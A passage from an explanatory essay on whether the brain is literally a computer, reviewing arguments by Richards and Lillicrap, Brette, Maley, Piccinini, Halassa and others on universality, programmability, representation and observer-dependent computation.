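With the repair, neuron-like parts of ordinary precision are enough to build a universal computer if memory is unlimited. A skull can't hold unlimited neurons, but a person can always fetch more paper, so the repaired argument ends up supporting the one about pencil and paper. It gives less support to the claim about the maggot, because even if engineers could build a universal computer from maggot neurons, it wouldn't follow that a maggot's brain, wired as it is, is one. In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette also disputes the appeal to universal networks.

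By their own definition, then, Richards and Lillicrap have a strong case for literate humans and an unfinished one for other animals.

### The everyday meaning of "computer"

Richards and Lillicrap also describe how people outside computer science use the word "computer", citing Cobb's essay as an example: they mean a manufactured device that takes in data, processes it in discrete steps and delivers a result. Richards and Lillicrap agree with Cobb that brains are not computers in this sense, and that such computers are a poor metaphor for brains. Brains do vast numbers of things at once, spread their representations over many cells, and actively control a body. The metaphor suits only a few things people do, such as long division or sorting a list.

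They conclude that the two sides have been using one word for two things and could stop arguing. Richards, who had been on one of those sides, posted a Twitter thread on the day the paper came out, saying that his exchanges there had changed his mind. The blog post *The debate on whether or not the brain is a computer* reproduces the thread. He had been telling people who used a different definition that they were wrong, which he now called "overly prescriptive". He said he was leaving the debate and from then on would only explain which definition he was using.

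This does more to settle whether the brain is a computer than to answer Cobb's main doubt, which was about the metaphor's usefulness. A definition cannot resolve that doubt. A laptop, a DNA computer and a clerk with a pencil can all in theory compute the same functions, so we learn nothing about how the brain works by classing it with them.

Richards and Lillicrap do offer some evidence of usefulness. Computer science has given neuroscientists the idea of retrieving a whole memory from a fragment of it, and methods from machine learning help to explain why the brain replays past experiences. These examples count against Cobb's pessimism, but neuroscientists could have borrowed the same ideas while treating the computer as only a metaphor.

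Steven Byrnes answers Cobb's book in the online essay *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*. He avoids the word "computer" for much the same reason that Richards and Lillicrap distinguish its meanings. He compares the brain to a mechanical adder, which runs one algorithm and has no separate software. A commenter told him that computer scientists would call any such machine a computer, and a programmable computer if it could load other algorithms. Byrnes accepted this in a February 2026 note. If the commenter is right, computer scientists use the word less uniformly than Richards and Lillicrap suppose, and a maggot's brain could be a computer without being a universal one.

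Byrnes also proposes a test based on replacing neurons with a computer. By his estimate, about 0.2% of the neurons in the human central nervous system deal directly with the outside world or the body, most of them in the retina. He claims that a fast enough computer, running the right program and connected by radio to those neurons, could in principle replace the other 99.8% and leave the person just as capable. A computer could not replace a spleen or a stomach in this way, because it cannot filter blood or make acid. This claim is more informative than universality because it is about what brains are for and could be false, but it is far beyond any experiment that anyone can do.

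Byrnes is less convincing about history. In Cobb's account, each comparison had run into limits, whereas Byrnes thinks people kept choosing clockwork, hydraulics and telephone exchanges because these machines can all run algorithms. One commenter agreed, noting that nobody compared the brain to an aeroplane when aeroplanes were new. But Helmholtz found the telegraph a very useful comparison, and it mainly carries messages rather than running algorithms.

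### A true statement that misleads

Other critics granted that the literal view might be true. In *The brain is a computer is a brain*, a response to Marcus and to Richards's 2018 article, Baria and Cross (2021) found the mathematical reasoning convincing but worried that most people do not understand "computer" in the mathematical sense. They wrote that a gun is literally a hole-puncher, since it puts holes in things, but that an institution campaigning on this slogan would have to reconsider if people began punching holes in their papers with rifles.

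Baria and Cross were most concerned that people who hear that brains are computers may conclude that computers are like brains, and so trust software more than they should and think less of human minds. At Stanford Medical Center, for example, administrators got access to Covid-19 vaccines before front-line staff and blamed an algorithm. Protesting staff chanted against the algorithm, although it was a fairly simple formula that a few people had designed. Baria and Cross ask whether the staff would have blamed the administrators if it had been called a "formula".

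That is a reasonable question, but the case is weak evidence about brains and computers, because nobody at Stanford had compared the two. Baria and Cross also cite Thibodeau and Boroditsky's crime experiments, which show that a metaphor can shift opinion, but they had no comparable experiment on the claim that the brain is a computer. Their advice to explain the claim carefully is still sound, and Richards and Lillicrap gave similar advice a year later, asking researchers to state which definition they meant.

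Baria and Cross also borrow an example from the neuroscientist Paul Cisek that applies to research as much as to public talk. Cisek observed in 1999 that a car is literally a device for turning chemical energy into motion. Someone who studied cars on that basis could learn a good deal about engines but would struggle to explain the steering wheel, which is there because a car is for taking people places.

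## What would make a brain a computer

Richards and Lillicrap hoped the two sides would stop arguing once everyone stated their definition. The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin thought the definitions themselves were worth arguing about. In *Metaphors We Live By* (2022), a commentary on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's book of that name, he objects to using "it is just semantics" to end a discussion, because the words scientists use affect what they notice. He points out that French speakers call a computer an *ordinateur*, a word that IBM's French marketing team chose in 1955 and that suggests someone who puts things in order. A French neuroscientist who compares the brain to a computer is therefore comparing it to an organiser rather than a calculator.

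In 2022 the neuroscientist Romain Brette and the philosopher Corey Maley each proposed a definition of a computer, and the two definitions classify some real cases differently. Brette's depends on whether anyone or anything can program the brain, and Maley's on whether the brain works on representations.

### Programs and programmers

In *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) defines a computer as a "programmable thing". A program is a set of explicit instructions that fully specifies in advance what the system will do. The definition covers laptops, quantum computers and programmable analog computers.

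Brette objects to the phrase "in theory" in Richards and Lillicrap's definition. For any computable function, somebody could in theory wire parts from a huge pile of electronic components into a circuit that computes it, but the pile is not a computer. To be one, it would need machinery that built the right circuit whenever a user gave it instructions. The same argument applies to networks of McCulloch and Pitts's logical cells, since a brain does not assemble neurons into circuits on instruction.

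In his 2026 book, Brette adds that the people who build such networks choose the connection strengths and then hold them fixed while the network runs. Nobody outside a brain chooses its connection strengths or holds them constant, and they keep changing as part of the brain's own activity. This is a strong objection to any argument that infers what a particular brain is from what neurons could do if someone rewired them.

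The objection that brains are not programmable is weaker against the argument about pencil and paper, since a person can follow new instructions without being rewired. In 2022 Brette accepted that an educated person might "literally and trivially" be a computer, though a brain, a cat or a young child is not. In the 2026 book, he denies that even a person can be one, because he says people are not programmable. His earlier view is more convincing, because the clerks once employed as "computers" followed instructions that other people wrote.

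Wilder Penfield, the neurosurgeon who discovered the maps of the body on the brain's surface, thought the brain was literally a computer and that the mind programmed it. Most neuroscientists do not believe in a separate mind, so Brette asks who the programmer is. He rules out evolution because genes do not specify the strength of each synapse, and because a programmer has a goal while natural selection does not. He also rules out learning because synapses change according to particular rules, so a brain cannot give itself just any program. A cat cannot program itself to play chess. Someone who could rewire the cat's brain might make it play, but then that person would be the programmer.

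The argument about learning goes too far, since a laptop's memory also changes only according to physical rules. A laptop is programmable because a user can get it to do almost anything by giving it the right input. A cat is not programmable by that standard, but someone who learns chess from a rulebook comes much closer.

### Laws and algorithms

A brain that nobody can program might still run a fixed algorithm, but Brette thinks this claim needs evidence too. Planets, for example, follow laws without running an algorithm, because they do not reach their next position through a series of elementary operations.

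Brette makes the same point about the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to describe a nerve impulse. The main one is

C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and I is the current an experimenter injects. The other three terms are the currents carried by sodium ions, potassium ions and a small leak. Each g is the maximum conductance for that current, meaning how easily it can flow at most, and each E is the voltage at which it stops. m, h and n describe the state of the channels that let the ions through, and they change with the voltage.

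To simulate a neuron, a computer calculates how fast the neuron's voltage is changing, updates the voltage for a tiny fraction of a millisecond, and repeats. This procedure is an algorithm, but the neuron does not follow it, because its voltage changes continuously as ions flow. Similarly, the accurate predictions of Shiu and colleagues' fly model are evidence about the fly's wiring, but they do not show that a fly goes through the steps of the simulation.

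The voltages inside a laptop also change continuously, and physicists can describe them with similar equations. Engineers designed the circuits so that they can also be described more simply, in 0s, 1s and separate steps. Brains might have a simpler description of this kind too, so the Hodgkin–Huxley equations don't rule out algorithms. But anyone who claims that brains run algorithms should be able to identify the elementary operations, and Brette thinks attempts at this, such as David Marr's account of vision, have had limited success.

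Brette also has an explanation for why computer terms seem to suit the brain. People transferred the word "computer" from human clerks to machines, along with other words for human mental acts, such as "memory". Neuroscientists then borrowed the terms back to explain the mind. Because of this double metaphor, "the brain retrieves a stored memory" can sound like an explanation when it only means that someone remembered something. However, engineers have since given "memory" a precise meaning, and a neuroscientist who uses the word in that sense and finds the mechanism has explained something.

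### Two ways to hold the number 86

Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, points out that we cannot use the mathematical theory of computation to determine which physical objects are computers. The theory describes what a computer can do once we have decided that something is one. Similarly, we can use number theory to work out whether a number is prime, but not to count the clouds in a photograph. Maley therefore looks for what the things we already call computers, from slide rules to laptops, have in common.

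His answer is that a computer has a mechanism that manipulates representations, and that this mechanism must respond to and change only the physical property that carries the representation. For example, the number 86 is 1010110 in binary (64 + 16 + 4 + 2). A digital machine can hold it in seven circuit elements, at 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 5 and 0 volts, while an analog machine can hold it in one element at 86 volts. Voltage represents the number in both machines, so a computation has to change voltages, and warming the circuit or painting it red does not count as one.

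When the two machines add 10, the analog voltage rises to 96. The digital machine must now hold 1100000, so four of its elements switch, but none goes above 5 volts. The analog machine represents a larger number with a larger voltage, while the digital machine uses voltages only to distinguish one digit from another. A loss of 0.2 volts would change the analog machine's original 86 to 85.8, but a digital element that dropped to 4.8 volts would still count as a 1.

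A slide rule is analog too, and it represents each number by a length proportional to the number's logarithm. Since log 2 + log 3 = log 6, putting the lengths for 2 and 3 end to end gives the length for 6. A slide rule has no program, and no slide rule, however long, could compute every computable function. Yet people who calculated for a living used slide rules. Maley concludes that computing requires neither programs nor universality. Brette holds that it requires programs, and Richards and Lillicrap hold that it requires universality. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (2023), Maley adds that many digital computers were also hard-wired for their tasks.

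Brette's definition of a computer can include some analog machines. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) describes general-purpose analog computers, which solve differential equations with components that add, multiply and integrate. Engineers can program them by connecting the components differently. But the definition excludes slide rules and simple pocket calculators. Brette could reasonably call these calculating devices rather than computers. They still compute, though, so a brain that nobody can program might compute too. In his 2026 book, Brette himself treats whether the brain computes and whether it is a computer as separate questions.

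Maley gives moths hunted by bats as an example of animals whose nervous systems compute. A moth's ear sends out spikes at a rate that rises with the loudness of the bat's call. When the call is faint, the bat is far away and the moth steers away from it. When the call is loud, the moth flies erratically or closes its wings. On Maley's account, the firing rate represents the loudness, and the moth's neural circuits use the rate to select a manoeuvre. This is analog computation because one magnitude represents another, as in Adrian's experiment on the frog.

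If experimenters made the nerve from the moth's ear fire rapidly in a silent room and the moth flew on as before, that would be evidence that its circuits do not use the firing rate. Maley would then have to give up this example or find another property that does the representing. The general claim that brains compute is harder to refute, since one circuit that passes the test would make it true. Maley accepts that much of what neurons do, like much of what other cells do, has nothing to do with computing.

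Anatomy can also be evidence that the brain does not perform a particular kind of computation. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* notes that a machine with no parts that can perform integration cannot be a general-purpose analog computer. Likewise, the brain's structure could refute the idea that thought runs on sentence-like symbols in the way traditional computer models suppose. Defenders of that idea can reply that one kind of network may be able to implement another kind of computer, so the anatomy would have to rule out that possibility too.

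### What counts as a representation

Maley's test is only as clear as the idea of representation, which Brette had already criticised. Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, points out that the cells that make the heart beat fire faster when an animal runs. An experimenter could estimate the animal's speed from these cells, but few people would say that the heart encodes running speed. A correlation that an observer can use is therefore not enough to make a code. Brette adds that a code needs a reader who knows what it stands for. If the brain contained such a reader, neuroscientists would still have to explain how the reader understood the code.

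The moth is a fairly easy case for Maley because its circuits only have to respond differently to different firing rates, and nothing inside it has to understand those rates. Brette also concedes that terms such as "code" can be appropriate where a sense organ turns a physical signal into a biological one, as the moth's ear does. Even there he sees complications. Many sensory neurons fire less when a stimulus stays constant, so the same rate may not always stand for the same loudness.

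Cobb's main doubts are about what happens deeper in the brain. Brette's *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019) argues that coding suggests a one-way chain from stimulus to response, whereas causes in the brain run in loops. This fits Cobb's picture of an active animal.

The neuroscientist Michael Halassa has a stronger example from inside the brain. Halassa, in *Is the Brain a Computer?*, describes how a fly works out which way it is travelling. A fly may point one way while the wind carries it partly sideways, so it has to combine its heading with its movement relative to its body. Research by Lyu, Abbott and Maimon in 2022 found that four groups of neurons each produce a wave of activity across a row of columns in the brain. The position of a wave's peak stands for a direction, and its height stands for how far the fly's movement points that way. Other neurons add up the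 four waves. For any two waves,

a cos(x − α) + b cos(x − β) = c cos(x − γ)

where x is the position along the row. The numbers c and γ are the length and direction of the arrow that results from putting an arrow of length a and direction α end to end with one of length b and direction β. Two equally high waves that peak 45 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead, for example, add up to a wave that peaks straight ahead. The neurons can therefore add arrows by adding activity.

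The connections have to shift the four waves by the right amounts, or the sum will point in the wrong direction. The fly connectome contains the right shifts. This is good evidence that the circuit does what the mathematics describes, especially since the connectome came out two years before the 2022 study and nobody drew it to fit the model.

Halassa accepts that this alone is not enough, since mathematics can also describe rivers and pendulums. He thinks the signal is a representation because other circuits use it according to what it stands for, and because disrupting this part of the brain impairs navigation but leaves other functions intact. One reader replied that a power supply is also necessary for navigation, though it doesn't represent a heading.

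The reader suggested a harder comparison, the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, weights on two spinning arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. The angle of the arms follows the engine's speed and controls how far the valve opens, yet many philosophers deny that it represents the speed. If it does, the governor computes by Maley's standard; otherwise, Maley and Halassa need to say what the fly has that the governor lacks.

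In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks neural representations must meet four conditions. They vary with something outside the system, are causally connected to it, can guide behaviour, and can occur when the thing itself is absent. The last condition helps to exclude the governor, whose arms drop when the engine stops. The fly's sense of heading does better, because the activity that carries it persists in the dark, when the fly cannot see landmarks.

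### Computation without representation

Piccinini believes that neurons represent things, but also that a system can compute without representing anything, a view he first set out in *Computation without Representation* (2008). Computer scientists often study machines that process meaningless symbols, such as a machine that checks whether a string has the same number of a's as b's. If such a machine computes, then computation does not require representation.

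On Piccinini's account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to turn inputs into outputs according to a rule that depends only on certain differences in the inputs. An electronic calculator, for example, depends on differences in voltage and not on the colour of its wires. He calls such a process medium-independent because another material with the right kinds of differences could do the same job.

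Maley objects that Piccinini's account makes a door lock a computer. A cylinder lock takes the heights along a key as its input, and its output is to turn or stay shut. The rule depends on the heights but not on the key's colour or metal, and the lock has the function of following it. The same argument applies to lawn sprinklers and the Watt governor. Piccinini could require that the rule be medium-independent by definition, as the rules of an abstract machine are, but the rules a brain follows are not set by definition. The objection is a serious problem for Piccinini, who does not want to count such devices as computers, and it shows how much Maley's own account depends on representation.

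The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta criticises Piccinini from the opposite direction, arguing in *The case against medium independence* (2024) that most signalling in the brain depends on its biological medium. This is plausible because, in the lobster's stomach circuit, one neuromodulator can change what the same wiring does. But engineers could try to reproduce a chemical's effects in another material, so the chemistry alone does not settle whether the signalling depends on its medium.

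Piccinini and Maley disagree more about definitions than about brains. Piccinini says neural computation is not digital, because it depends on the rate or timing of spikes. He says it is also not analog in his technical sense, because the spikes are mostly all or nothing. But he agrees that brains are analog computers under Maley's definition of "analog".

### One circuit, several computations

Even if a brain computes, it may be unclear which computation it performs. Take a circuit whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage means 1 and low means 0, the circuit computes "and". If the meanings are swapped, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same circuit computes "or". An engineer settles the question by deciding what the voltages mean. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, call brains "non-constructed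 computers" because nobody made such a decision for them. The paper shows that some systems perform infinitely many computations, depending on how an observer translates their physical states into symbols.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, conclude that computation always depends on an observer, who has to choose the system's boundaries, its states and what those states mean. They defend the computer scientist Alexander Lerchner's claim that people who believe a computation could produce consciousness commit an "abstraction fallacy" by mistaking a description of a physical process for the process itself. They think even Piccinini's account, which ties computation to physical mechanisms, does not avoid this problem.

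Piccinini and the engineer Neal Anderson proposed a stricter test in a 2024 book. Kersten (2026) explains in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation* that the test requires a system's physical states to carry as much information as the computational states they correspond to. This excludes far-fetched translations that treat a rock as a computer when the observer has supplied the answers. The test does not seem to settle whether a circuit computes "and" or "or", because swapping the labels on its two voltages loses no information.

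The fly's surroundings help to determine what the waves in its brain represent. An observer could assign other meanings to the waves, but only some meanings match the direction in which the fly is travelling, and those explain how it finds its way. This is a reason to prefer Maley's account to one without representation. Scientists still have to choose where the circuit begins and ends, but they make similar choices when they study the heart, without concluding that its pumping depends on an observer.

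Bishop and Nasuto focus mainly on consciousness, which they think depends on the physical organisation of living things rather than on computation. Anderson and Piccinini also doubt that computation is enough for consciousness, although they think it can explain cognition. Someone can therefore hold that brains compute without accepting that a computer running the right program would be conscious.
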